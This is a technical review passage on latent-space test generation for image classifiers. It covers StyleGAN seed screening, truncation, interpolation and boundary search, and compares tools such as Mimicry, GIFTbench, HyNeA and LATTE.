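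This is the most direct comparison of StyleGAN and diffusion for testing classifiers in 2026, but it does not isolate the effect of the generator. HyNeA's gradients probably account for much of its lead. Mimicry also works by mixing in features of another class, so some loss of the original label comes from the method and not necessarily from StyleGAN. Comparing Mimicry with GIFTbench is fairer because both search without gradients. GIFTbench's diffusion model kept the label more often (0.46 against 0.29) and took about twice as long, but the two tools search differently and covered different sets of classes.

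No study yet seems to have kept the search the same and replaced only StyleGAN with a diffusion model. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) compares GANs with diffusion models for a related task, testing programs that look up similar images, but it includes DCGAN and CycleGAN, not StyleGAN.

GIFTbench may also underestimate diffusion models because of how it adds noise. Stable Diffusion's latent vector in these experiments has 16,384 numbers and should look like a sample from a standard normal distribution. The squared length of such a vector is almost always close to 16,384, and is below about 16,800 in 99 percent of cases. Adding noise repeatedly makes the vectors longer. Once the total added noise has a standard deviation of only 0.16 per number, half of them have squared lengths above that value, where the model generates images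 unreliably.

Weissl and colleagues calculate that this had probably happened to more than half of the vectors by the end of an average ImageNet search. Nothing in the search prevents it, because a broken picture that the classifier mislabels counts as a success. Their calculation may overstate how fast the vectors drift, because it treats the step size as the variance of the noise. In the formula Maryam and colleagues published, the step size is the standard deviation, which spreads the vectors more slowly when the steps are small.

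Mimicry mostly failed on face photographs from the CelebA collection. The classifier there detects separate attributes, such as glasses or a smile, rather than choosing among competing classes. Mimicry therefore had no target class from which to draw a second image, and it barely lowered the classifier's confidence. HyNeA changed the prediction every time, even though its diffusion model had no information about the attributes, because it used the classifier's gradient to determine what to change. HyNeA took 221 seconds per image, compared with 52 for Mimicry and 1,217 for GIFTbench.

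HyNeA can only do this if the tester has the classifier's weights and enough memory to trace the calculation through every denoising step. A tester who can only send images to a classifier and read its confidence scores has to use a search like Mimicry's or GIFTbench's. These searches try hundreds or thousands of images for each result, so StyleGAN's speed of a few milliseconds per image is a strong reason to use it.

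## Drawing and screening the starting images

Every latent-space search needs a seed, a latent vector whose image shows a known class. A program can produce one in a few milliseconds with a class-conditional StyleGAN. It chooses a class, say "5", draws a random vector z, renders the image and passes it to the classifier under test. If the classifier labels the image "5", the program keeps z as a seed. Otherwise it draws a new z and tries again.

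Weißl and colleagues follow this procedure in Mimicry. They discard any seed that the classifier mislabels because it is "already failure-inducing", and their search is meant to start inside a class and move to its edge. A tester who stores z, the class and the noise can regenerate the exact image later.

### Stricter gates

In their study of truncation, Merabishvili and colleagues set three conditions for a seed:

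- The classifier ranks the intended class first.
- Its confidence in that class reaches a minimum, p_min.
- Its margin, the confidence in the first class minus the confidence in the second, reaches a minimum, δ.

The paper does not report the values of p_min and δ. The two conditions partly overlap. Confidences add up to 1, so if the first class has confidence p, the second can have at most 1 − p, and the margin is at least 2p − 1. A minimum confidence of 0.9 therefore guarantees a margin of 0.8, and adding a margin gate of 0.5 would reject no more seeds. A minimum confidence of 0.6 guarantees a margin of only 0.2, so a margin gate of 0.4 can reject more seeds. A seed with confidences of 0.66 for "5" and 0.24 for "6" passes both gates, but it would fail the margin gate if the confidence for "6" were 0.33.

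The study also requires an SSIM of 0.95 and an L2 distance of 0.2. These measures compare two images, so they cannot apply to a single new seed. The program uses them mainly after the search, to compare the altered image with the starting image. The classifier gates cannot apply at that point, because the altered image counts only if the classifier's prediction has changed.

| Image | Top-ranked class | Minimum confidence and margin | SSIM and L2 limits |
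|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh seed | Intended class | Yes | No |
| Seed after truncation | Intended class | Yes | Yes, probably against the fresh seed |
| Mixed image after the search | Any other class | No | Yes, against the truncated seed |

The paper does not name the reference image for truncated seeds, hence the word "probably". It also gives no scale for the L2 limit. If 0.2 is the total distance for a 32-by-32 colour image with brightness from 0 to 1, the typical change per colour value is about one grey level in 256, which is too small to see. If it is an average per pixel, the typical change can be about 51 grey levels, and the SSIM limit will usually be the stricter one. An SSIM limit of 0.95 allows little change under either reading, given that the blurred photograph of a boat in the original SSIM paper scored 0.71.

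### What the gates throw away

When the classifier mislabels the image generated from a new seed, either the generator produced a bad image or the classifier failed on a good one. The program rejects the seed in both cases, without human review.

Keeping only the images that the classifier assigns to the requested class can discard many real failures. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Weißl and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.81 on the held-out images. Suppose it is equally accurate on well-drawn generated images, that 90 of every 100 images show the requested class, and that the classifier returns the requested class for 2 of the 10 bad images. It then accepts about 73 good images and 2 bad ones. Of the 25 it rejects, about 17 are good images that it misclassified, so about two-thirds of the rejects would be real failures found without any search.

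The figure of 90 is invented, but conditional generators do sometimes produce images that don't match the request. Dobler, Hübscher and colleagues (2022), in *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs*, trained StyleGAN2-ADA on about 80,000 paintings and checked up to 100 images per generator by hand. The images matched 91 percent of the requested conditions when the request covered only content, such as trees or sky, and 83 percent when it also covered emotion, style, genre and painter. The mood of a painting is harder to judge than whether a picture shows a truck, so a CIFAR-10 generator may do better. Still, these error rates are close enough to the classifier's own that a tester can't assume the generator was at fault when a seed is rejected. In the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, the GAN lost 31 of its 100 CIFAR-10 seeds at this step, and that count alone doesn't show how many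 of the errors came from the generator and how many from the classifier.

Redrawing also hides differences between classes. Mimicry's evaluation used ten seeds per class. If a classifier recognises 95 percent of ships but only 65 percent of cats, the program still produces ten seeds for each, and the ten cats are all images the classifier gets right. Only a record of the rejected draws, which is easy to keep, would show that cats took more attempts.

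A confidence gate strengthens the bias because it also removes images that the classifier labels correctly but with low confidence. These images are closest to the decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to change the predicted label. The remaining seeds tend to be typical examples that the search has to change more, so people are more likely to stop seeing the original class. If each classifier is used to screen its own seeds, a weak classifier also starts from easier images than a strong one. A fair comparison therefore needs a single list of seeds selected without using either classifier.

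A bad image can also pass the gates, because a classifier sometimes assigns it the requested class by luck. Merabishvili and colleagues show an MNIST seed that the classifier labeled as the intended digit although people judged the image invalid.

A person could sort the 25 rejected images in the example within minutes, and would find 17 failures. Checking the 75 accepted images would also catch the two bad seeds. For larger sets of images, an independent classifier can reduce the work. If it returns the requested class and the classifier under test does not, the image is probably a real failure and should go to a person. If neither returns the requested class, the image is probably badly drawn. The second classifier should have a different design and, if possible, different training data, because two networks trained on the same pictures tend to fail on the same images, and their shared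 failures would look like bad drawings. Neither Mimicry nor the truncation study describes such a check on its rejected seeds.

### How truncation works

A tester can also improve the seeds before screening them. Truncation moves w towards the average latent vector, w̄:

w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Real vectors have 512 numbers, but this example uses two. If w̄ = (1, 2) and w = (5, −2), then w − w̄ = (4, −4). With ψ = 0.6, the program keeps 60 percent of that difference, so w' = (1 + 2.4, 2 − 2.4) = (3.4, −0.4). With ψ = 1, w is unchanged, and with ψ = 0, every seed produces w̄.

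Karras and colleagues explain that a generator learns rare kinds of image badly because they make up little of the training data. Truncation moves the vector away from the regions that produce them, which improves average image quality but removes some variety. In their face generator, w̄ itself produces a plausible average face.

The variety lost through truncation can outweigh the gain in image quality. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps" (2023)* reports that truncation at ψ = 0.5 worsened a StyleGAN2's FID from about 37 to about 81, because FID rises when a set of images has little variety. A tester who judged the images one at a time might well prefer the truncated ones.

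The program can also truncate only some layers. Truncating the coarse layers makes the overall shape more typical but leaves colour and fine detail unchanged. The main testing experiments vary ψ and mostly do not explore this option.

### One average for all classes

Truncation could pull an image out of its class if all classes share one average, as they do in NVIDIA's code for StyleGAN2-ADA. The mapping network stores a single average vector of 512 numbers. During training, the program moves this average 0.2 percent of the way towards the mean of each new batch, whatever classes the batch contains. The synthesis network receives class information only through w, so at ψ = 0, requests for a 3 and an 8 give the same picture.

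Merabishvili and colleagues used generators of this family. They describe truncation towards "the running average" and do not mention separate averages, so their seeds were very probably all pulled towards one shared point.

Dobler and colleagues used flower paintings to demonstrate the problem. As they lowered ψ, the flowers gradually disappeared, and the image at the shared average was not a good painting. They attribute this to the variety of the collection. Aligned portraits share a layout, so their average is still a face, but the paintings do not. CIFAR-10, which includes aeroplanes, frogs and trucks, is probably more like the paintings in this respect.

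Their solution is to use a separate average for each class. Suppose that in the example above the average for the requested class is (4, −1). Truncating w = (5, −2) towards it with ψ = 0.6 gives (4.6, −1.6), which is still near the other members of the class, while the shared average gave (3.4, −0.4). With this change, the flower paintings still showed flowers at every value of ψ. The program computes a class average by running many random vectors through the mapping network alone, so a tester can add it to an existing generator with little computation and no retraining.

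Other designers have also moved away from truncating towards a single average. *Self-Distilled StyleGAN (2022)* truncates towards one of several centres, which gave a better FID than the global average at the same ψ, and the advantage grew as truncation got stronger. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis (2023)* truncates first towards the overall average and then towards the average for the prompt. At ψ = 0.6, the result is 36 percent the original vector, 24 percent the overall average and 40 percent the prompt's average.

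### Adaptive truncation and the first-flip search

With a fixed ψ, the program truncates every seed equally, including those that would pass without truncation. Merabishvili and colleagues therefore also tried adaptive truncation, which starts at ψ = 1 and works down through 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 until the seed passes. For example, a seed may get 0.45 for "5" and 0.40 for "6" at ψ = 1, fail again at 0.95 and 0.90, and pass at 0.85. The search then starts from the version at 0.85. The random vector z and the noise stay fixed throughout, so only truncation changes the picture.

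A "salvaged" seed has only just passed, so it tends to lie close to the decision boundary, and a small further change may alter its classification. Salvaging therefore partly offsets the bias of the confidence gate, which removes seeds near the boundary. It does not recover the failures that screening discards. If the classifier was wrong about a clear image at ψ = 1, the program alters the image until the classifier is right and only then starts searching for a mistake.

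The same study introduces the first-flip search, which uses only truncation. It starts with a seed that the classifier labels correctly at ψ = 1, then lowers ψ step by step and stops when the predicted label changes. It doesn't require a second image, a choice of layers or a search for a mixing weight. A schedule from 1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 requires at most 11 images per seed.

Merabishvili and colleagues suggest that this works because truncation can raise confidence in a competing class from a low value at ψ = 1, even though it normally makes an image more typical and the classifier more confident. In one of their examples, the MNIST seed that people had rejected became a recognisable digit at ψ = 0.55, but the classifier then misclassified it.

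Because the average is shared, some of the flips may not be classifier errors. If lowering ψ pulls a 3 towards a point that belongs to no digit, the image may stop being a 3, and the classifier may be right to change its label. The published algorithm also has no SSIM or L2 check, although the accompanying text mentions one. The human check at the end therefore matters even more for first-flip than for mixing.

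### What the truncation study found

Merabishvili and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They compared eight settings: first-flip and seven ways of preparing seeds for a mixing search (no truncation, five fixed values of ψ, and adaptive truncation). The mixing search blends the seed with an image of a competing class and uses binary search to find the smallest mixing weight that flips the classifier's prediction.

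Each setting produced 25 flipped images per dataset. Two assessors saw each image and its seed's class, but not the setting or the classifier's answer, and decided whether the image was a valid example of that class. They discussed disagreements until they agreed. A "yes" therefore means the image kept its seed's label, which is a stronger claim than validity in the usual sense. But assessors who are told the expected class may be more willing to accept a doubtful image than if they had to name the class themselves.

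The table shows how many of the 25 images the assessors accepted and how many seeds the program drew to get them.

| Setting | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 from 504 | 23 from 431 | 13 from 275 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 12 from 518 | 24 from 502 | 13 from 249 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 16 from 461 | 25 from 718 | 16 from 252 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 14 from 549 | 25 from 706 | 15 from 249 |
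| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 from 455 | 24 from 392 | 17 from 158 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 from 448 | 25 from 526 | 16 from 118 |
| Mixing, adaptive truncation | 15 from 161 | 22 from 169 | 13 from 255 |
| First-flip | 19 from 499 | 25 from 93 | 16 from 266 |

The paper also lists a "fault rate" for each setting, calculated as the number of valid images divided by the number of seeds. For MNIST without truncation, 11 divided by 504 gives the reported 2.18 percent. The rate measures how productive the seeds were, not how often the classifier fails. It also doesn't match the paper's definition of fault detection, which is the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong. That share would be 100 percent in every setting, because every image the assessors saw had already flipped the classifier's prediction.

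The seed counts are a little unclear. The stated design is 20 seeds per class for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, or 200 in all, reused across settings, but the table lists up to 718. The column may count repeated attempts with the same seeds, but the paper does not explain it.

On MNIST, moderate truncation clearly helped, raising the share of valid images from 44 percent without truncation to 80 percent at ψ = 0.6. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is about 0.02. At that level, the shared average had not pulled most of these digits out of their class. However, 25 images are too few to establish 0.6 as the best value, since the counts of 14 and 17 valid images at neighbouring values could easily differ from 20 by chance. On Fashion MNIST, 23 of 25 images were valid without truncation, so there was little to improve.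 On CIFAR-10, the rise from 13 to 17 valid images could be due to chance.

On MNIST, the advantage of adaptive truncation was that it needed fewer seeds. It produced 15 valid images from 161 seeds, about 11 seeds for each, compared with 23 at ψ = 0.6 and 46 without truncation. Twelve of the 15 came from salvaged seeds. This saves computing time, though StyleGAN needs little of it. Merabishvili and colleagues describe the saving as one of human effort, but people only inspect the flipped images, and every setting had 25 of those. Assessors inspected 1.7 images for each valid one with adaptive truncation, and only 1.25 at ψ = 0.6.

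Adaptive truncation lost its advantage on CIFAR-10, where it produced 13 valid images from 255 seeds, compared with 13 from 275 without truncation. A fixed ψ of 0.5 produced 16 from 118. Strong truncation probably helps because it brings the seed and the competing image closer together, so a mixture of the two can cross the decision boundary and still be similar enough to the seed to pass the SSIM limit. Adaptive truncation doesn't have this effect on seeds that pass at ψ = 1, because it leaves them unchanged.

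The paper concludes from its comparison that first-flip is the most efficient way to find faults, but its abstract says that mixing has the higher fault detection rate. Neither statement holds for all three datasets. On Fashion MNIST, first-flip produced by far the most valid images per seed, with 25 from 93 seeds. On MNIST, it needed 499 seeds for 19 valid images, which is about as many seeds per image as mixing at ψ = 0.6 and more than twice as many as adaptive mixing. On CIFAR-10, mixing at ψ = 0.5 produced more than twice as many valid images per seed as first-flip.

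Truncation also made the valid images less diverse. The study measured diversity as the average LPIPS distance between pairs of valid images, where higher values mean more diversity.

| Setting | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 0.194 | 0.240 | 0.424 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.383 |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.338 |
| Mixing, adaptive truncation | 0.252 | 0.214 | 0.421 |
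| First-flip | 0.156 | 0.227 | 0.386 |

At ψ = 0.5, diversity was 20 to 29 percent lower than without truncation, which is why Merabishvili and colleagues did not go below that value. They also warn that strong truncation can inflate validity, because a generator that repeatedly produces nearly the same good image will satisfy every assessor. Adaptive truncation largely avoided the loss of diversity, presumably because many seeds passed with little or no truncation. On MNIST it had the highest diversity of all settings, though an average over 15 images is not very precise.

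For a new dataset, these results support trying both a fixed ψ between 0.5 and 0.8 and adaptive truncation on a small batch, then having people check the images from each. The results come from small images and fairly simple classifiers, and the experiments did not include truncating toward a separate average for each class. That may be the most promising change for CIFAR-10, whose classes have the least in common.

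### Starting from a real photograph

A tester can start from a real image that people have already labelled, which avoids having to decide what a generated image shows. The program then has to find a latent vector that reproduces the real image, a step called GAN inversion. Inversion also lets a tester start from a particular photograph, such as one that a deployed classifier got wrong, and search the latent space near it.

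The usual way to find a latent vector that reproduces a photograph is itself a search. *Supplementary Material for StyleGAN-XL* (2022) describes one for ImageNet photographs. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger assumed the photograph's class was unknown and estimated it with a separate classifier. They then ran 10,000 random vectors through the mapping network, with classes drawn according to that estimate, and averaged the results to get a starting vector, w. In each of 1,000 steps, the program rendered an image, measured its LPIPS distance from the photograph, and adjusted w to reduce the distance. StyleGAN-XL takes about 0.1 seconds to render a 512 by 512 pixel image on the graphics card they used, so the rendering alone takes well over a minute per photograph, whereas a freshly drawn seed needs only one rendering.

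The average SSIM between these copies and the original photographs was 0.33, compared with 0.26 for copies made with BigGAN. They would fail the truncation study's limit of 0.95. A copy may therefore not match its photograph's label, and someone still has to check, for example, that the copy of a hen looks like a hen. Inversion can also introduce a selection effect, because a generator is likely to reproduce unusual photographs worst, and those may be the most useful for testing.

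A closer copy is possible in W+, because the program can adjust each layer's vector separately, but the copy is harder to edit. Dobler and colleagues describe this trade-off in their review of inversion methods. Image2StyleGAN, one of the first practical methods, searches W+, while the StyleGAN2 paper uses the smaller space W for easier editing. During training, the generator draws each image from one vector or, with style mixing, from two. A search in W+ can give every layer a different vector, producing combinations that never occurred in training. The copy may look right, but a step that would change a normal seed smoothly can distort it.

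Their own attempt with the Mona Lisa illustrates both difficulties. They tried W+ and two related spaces and chose the best copy, which was still clearly different from the painting. They then moved its vector in the direction that separates paintings labelled "fear" from those labelled "awe". Moving it towards fear turned the woman into a grim-looking man, and moving it towards awe made her skin noticeably lighter. If a classifier's output changed after such an edit, a tester could not attribute the change to the picture's mood.

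W is usually better for boundary tests, since the search will alter the image anyway and needs a starting point that responds smoothly to changes. W+ makes more sense when the test concerns a specific photograph and the planned changes are small. Fine-tuning the generator around each inverted vector improves the copy while keeping the vector in W, but it leaves the tester with a slightly different generator for every seed.

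## Interpolating between two latent vectors

Once a seed has passed screening, the program can mix it with a target, a second latent vector whose image shows another class:

w' = (1 − λ)w_source + λw_target

The mixing weight λ is the target vector's share of the interpolated vector w'. If w_source = (4, 0) and w_target = (0, 8), a weight of 0.25 gives w' = (3, 2). The generator produces the source image at λ = 0 and the target image at λ = 1, and the images in between change gradually from one to the other. Truncation uses the same formula with the average vector as the target and λ = 1 − ψ. In the Mimicry paper (Weißl et al.), the weight κ is the source's share instead, so κ = 0.7 corresponds to λ = 0.3.

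### Choosing the target

Mimicry takes the class that the classifier ranks second for the source image and samples a random latent vector of that class. *Deep Learning System Boundary Testing through Latent Space Style Mixing* (Abdellatif, Riccio and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's first version. In the paper's example, the classifier's confidence is 0.4 for "5", 0.2 for "6" and at most 0.1 for any other class, so Mimicry samples a vector for a "6". The boundary with "6" is probably the closest, so a small change may be enough to cross it. If no mixture with this vector works, Mimicry ranks the classes again for the latest mixed image and samples a new target vector, possibly of a different class. Merabishvili and colleagues instead try several of the highest-ranked rival classes in turn and stop at the first acceptable change in the predicted class.

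The ranking is less useful when the classifier is certain. Abdellatif and colleagues compared 100 MNIST seeds with confidences below 1 to 100 with a confidence of exactly 1.0, where they considered the classifier to give no guidance. Within its budget, Mimicry changed the predicted class for 98 of the less certain seeds and 64 of the fully certain ones. When they required the new prediction to be the target's class, the numbers fell to 82 and 8. A tester could still rank the other classes by their logits, but the runner-up may mean little when the seed is so far from a decision boundary.

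Even a clear second place does not guarantee that the two classes look at all alike. Weißl and colleagues note that a 7 has meaningful boundaries with 1 and 5 but probably not with 8. As the bar of a 7 gets shorter, the digit gradually becomes a 1, and every stage is plausible handwriting. There is no such series between a teddy bear and a pizza, so the generator produces images of objects that don't exist. When Weißl and colleagues had people assess Mimicry's ImageNet images, the assessors recognised the source class in only 19 percent of cases on average and the target class in 6 percent. A tester can reduce the problem by listing in advance the pairs of classes that people might actually confuse.

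### Averaging in Z

The formula also works with the random vectors z, but the plain average of two vectors in Z is unusually short. Each of the 512 numbers in z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the squared length averages 512 and the length is close to √512, or 22.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging two independent vectors halves the variance of each number, so the midpoint's length is close to √256, or 16, which is more than nine standard deviations below the typical length.

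White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, described the same effect for vectors of 100 numbers, whose length falls from about 10 to 7 at the midpoint. He proposed spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which follows the surface of a sphere instead of cutting through its inside:

z' = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] z_source + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] z_target

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. Independent 512-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular, so at λ = 0.5 each gets a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the length stays at 22.6. In White's examples from a DCGAN, the images in the middle of the straight path were visibly worse than those on the curved one.

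*On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) supports slerp with a proof that if the endpoints are spread evenly over a sphere, the interpolated points are too. Linear interpolation changes the distribution for all the usual choices of latent distribution, including the normal. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) agrees that linear interpolation washes out images, but points out that slerp can produce vectors longer than the usual range. It describes a simple alternative in which the vectors are averaged and the result is rescaled. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) adds that a correct length does not ensure a realistic image. For example, a vector of 512 ones has exactly the right length but looks nothing like a random draw.

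The objection about length does not apply to StyleGAN, because NVIDIA's code rescales z before the mapping network processes it. The code divides z by the root mean square of its numbers, which gives every vector a length of 22.6. A midpoint of length 16 is therefore stretched to 22.6, and it points in the same direction as the slerp midpoint. At other values of λ, the two methods follow the same arc at slightly different speeds. With perpendicular vectors and λ = 0.25, straight mixing turns the vector 18 degrees away from the source and slerp turns it 22.5 degrees.

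Testers still have good reasons to avoid Z. Its features are more entangled than those in W. In a class-conditional generator, z also does not contain the class, which enters the mapping network separately. A tester who mixes the z of a 5 with the z of a 6 must still choose which digit to request, and the generator should draw that digit at every mixing weight. Vectors in W already include the effect of the class, so a path between them can lead from one digit to the other.

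### Are midpoints in W familiar to the generator?

Vectors in W have no fixed length, and Karras and colleagues use linear interpolation there. The midpoint of two independent vectors is typically 71 percent as far from the average vector as the endpoints are. Truncation with ψ = 0.71 would bring a vector equally close. This shift is mild, since Karras and colleagues used ψ = 0.7 on the lower-resolution layers for their own sample images.

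The midpoint could still fall into a gap where the mapping network produces no vectors. Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) studied the shape of W in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* by generating a million vectors with a StyleGAN2 trained on faces. The last step of the mapping network multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, which badly skews the distribution. They reversed this step by multiplying the negative numbers by 5 and found a distribution with a single peak that was close to normal, although it failed formal tests of normality.

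As a check, they fitted a normal distribution to the corrected vectors and generated faces from new samples. The FID was 3.28, close to the 2.81 of the generator's own vectors. A normal distribution fitted directly to W gave an FID of 76.63. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, also found a nearly normal distribution after the same correction.

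With a single peak, there is no empty region between two groups of vectors, so a midpoint should usually be safe. However, the last step of the mapping network bends the path slightly. Suppose one number is 2 in the source and −2 in the target before that step. In W these become 2 and −0.4, which average to 0.8, whereas averaging before the step gives 0. A tester can avoid this by reversing the step, averaging, and applying the step again.

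The StyleGAN paper contains some evidence that midpoints are worse than endpoints. Karras and colleagues measured a perceptual path length of 195.9 at the ends of paths through W and 234.0 when they sampled the whole path.

These results come from generators that each produce one kind of subject, such as faces. A class-conditional generator of frogs and trucks may well have a separate cluster for each class, with a gap between them. The flower paintings that lost their flowers near the shared average suggest this. A simple control is to also mix pairs of vectors from the same class. If people reject many of those midpoints too, the problem is with mixing in general rather than the difference between classes.

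Interpolation needs more care when the seeds are recovered from photographs. Wulff and Torralba inverted 80 photographs of faces, cars, horses and churches into W+, with and without a penalty for vectors far from the usual distribution. They then showed 22 people pairs of midpoint images, one from each method, and the penalised midpoint was judged more realistic in 70 percent of comparisons. The preference was strongest for faces, at 90 percent, and weakest for churches, at 57 percent.

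### One weight, swapped layers or one weight per layer

The program can mix each layer's copy of w differently. A generator of 32-by-32 images has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7 from coarse to fine. The table gives invented weights for three kinds of mixture.

| Mixture | λ for layers 0 to 7 |
|---|---|
| One weight for the whole vector | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Swapped layers | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
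| Separate weight for each layer | 0, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 1 |

Interpolating with a single weight changes shape, texture and colour together. If the source is a red car and the target a white lorry, the outline gets boxier while the paint gets paler. When the classifier's prediction changes, the tester can't tell which change caused it, and the new outline may well have changed the correct label too.

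Swapping, which Mimicry's first version used, replaces the source's vector with the target's in only some layers. Eight layers allow 256 combinations, but Abdellatif and colleagues used only eight: layers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 individually, 3 and 4 together, 5 and 6 together, and 3 to 6 together. They never swapped layers 0 to 2, because these control the basic shape. In the car example, swapping layer 7 mostly changes the colour, while swapping layers 3 to 6 also changes texture and smaller parts such as windows.

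The layers that produce a flip suggest what the classifier relies on. For seeds classified with less than full confidence, successful swaps often involved only the finest layers. Seeds classified with full confidence usually needed layers 3 to 6 swapped together. If swapping layer 7 alone turns a "car" into a "lorry", the classifier is probably relying too much on colour, since the outline is still a car's.

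A swap can also damage the image, because the layers receive mismatched vectors. Style mixing during training limits the damage, but NVIDIA's training settings for CIFAR-10 turn it off, so a pretrained CIFAR-10 generator that follows these settings was not trained on mixed vectors. The settings also turn off the penalty that makes equal steps in W produce similar changes in the image.

With a separate weight for each layer, the program can keep the car's outline, move the texture 30 percent of the way towards the lorry's and take the colour entirely from the lorry. The journal version of Mimicry uses this method. The method includes the other two as special cases, since all eight weights can be equal or each can be 0 or 1. Mimicry uses an evolutionary search because a simple search along a line can't choose eight separate weights.

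Merabishvili and colleagues apply a single interpolation weight to selected layers only, so they can leave the coarse layers unchanged and still search for just one number.

### Finding the flip by binary search

When a single weight controls the interpolation, the program can find where the classifier's label changes by repeatedly halving the range of weights that contains the change. Suppose the classifier labels the source "5" and the target "6". The program first tests the midpoint. If the label is still "5", the program searches the upper half of the range next. Otherwise, it searches the lower half.

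| Step | λ tried | Confidence in "5" | Confidence in "6" | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40625 to 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.421875 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40625 to 0.421875 |

After six steps, the program has two almost identical images, one on each side of the boundary. It saves the one at λ = 0.421875 as the boundary image. The range starts with a width of 1 and halves at each step, so after T steps its width is 2 to the power −T. Six steps locate a crossing to within 1/64, or about 0.016, and ten steps to within about 0.001. Matching the precision of six steps by testing evenly spaced weights would take about 64 images.

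The search always finds a crossing if the classifier returns different labels at the two ends, but not necessarily the first one. Suppose the classifier also returns "8" for weights between 0.10 and 0.20. The program gets "6" at 0.5 and "5" at 0.25, so it never tests a weight below 0.25. It reports a crossing near 0.42, although the smallest is at 0.10. Merabishvili and colleagues wanted to find the smallest weight that changes the label, but binary search guarantees this only if the label changes once along the line.

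Missing an early crossing matters because the image there is closer to the seed, so people are more likely to see the original class in it, and it is more likely to pass the SSIM and L2 limits. The tester can first try every multiple of 0.05, which takes about 20 images, and then run the binary search below the first flip. With StyleGAN2, the extra images take roughly a tenth of a second. This method can still miss intervals narrower than 0.05.

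### When no label is correct

Along a path from a 5 to a 6, both the classifier's label and the label people would give must change at some point. Suppose the classifier's label changes to "6" at a mixing weight of λ = 0.42, while most people still see a 5 until λ = 0.50. The classifier is wrong between 0.42 and 0.50 and correct above 0.50. Binary search finds only the point where the classifier's label changes, so the mixing weight alone cannot show whether that change is an error.

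Near the point where people stop seeing one class and start seeing the other, an image may have no correct label. If half of them see a 5 and half see a 6, it is sensible for the classifier to give each class a confidence of 0.5, and ranking either one first should not count as a fault unless the test has a rule for split judgements. Such images are common in boundary testing. In the human study by Weißl and colleagues, assessors recognised the source class in 46 percent of Mimicry's MNIST images on average and the target class in 42 percent.

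The midpoint between the latent vectors for images of two unrelated objects may generate an image that shows neither. For example, the midpoint between a frog and a lorry may be a greenish shape that nobody can name, which makes the image invalid for the task, not just ambiguous.

### LATTE: many targets and one fixed step

A tester can also skip the search and try a large number of targets. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) does this with LATTE, which calls its targets anchors. LATTE generates images with a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that represents an image with entries from a learned codebook of 512 entries. The seeds and anchors are real images from the dataset, so their labels are known.

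LATTE picks another class at random, picks a random image from it as the anchor, and encodes both the seed and the anchor. It divides the line between the two encodings into ten equal segments and moves the seed's encoding three segments towards the anchor's, which is linear interpolation with λ = 0.3. It then replaces the result with the nearest codebook entries, decodes it into an image and runs the classifier. If the prediction differs from the prediction for the seed, LATTE records a failure. Each pair of seed and anchor produces one image, so LATTE can process many pairs at once.

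Duan and colleagues used five datasets with two classifiers each:

- LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 for MNIST
- two small custom networks for FashionMNIST
- ALL-CNN-A and ALL-CNN-B for SVHN
- VGG16 and ResNet18 for CIFAR-10
- VGG19 and ResNet50 for ImageNet

The paper compares LATTE with SINVAD and Mimicry on three of the datasets. Each tool started from 100 correctly classified seeds and generated 10,000 images per seed. The table shows the failure counts, averaged over ten runs. The paper does not explain exactly how it combines the counts from the 100 seeds.

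| Classifier | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE found 9 to 29 percent more failures than Mimicry and took about a quarter as long. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it took 8 to 10 seconds per 10,000 images, compared with 38 to 42 for Mimicry. LATTE produced at least one failure for every seed, and Mimicry did so for 98 or 99 percent of seeds. LATTE's failures also covered more of the possible wrong classes, partly because it draws anchors from every other class.

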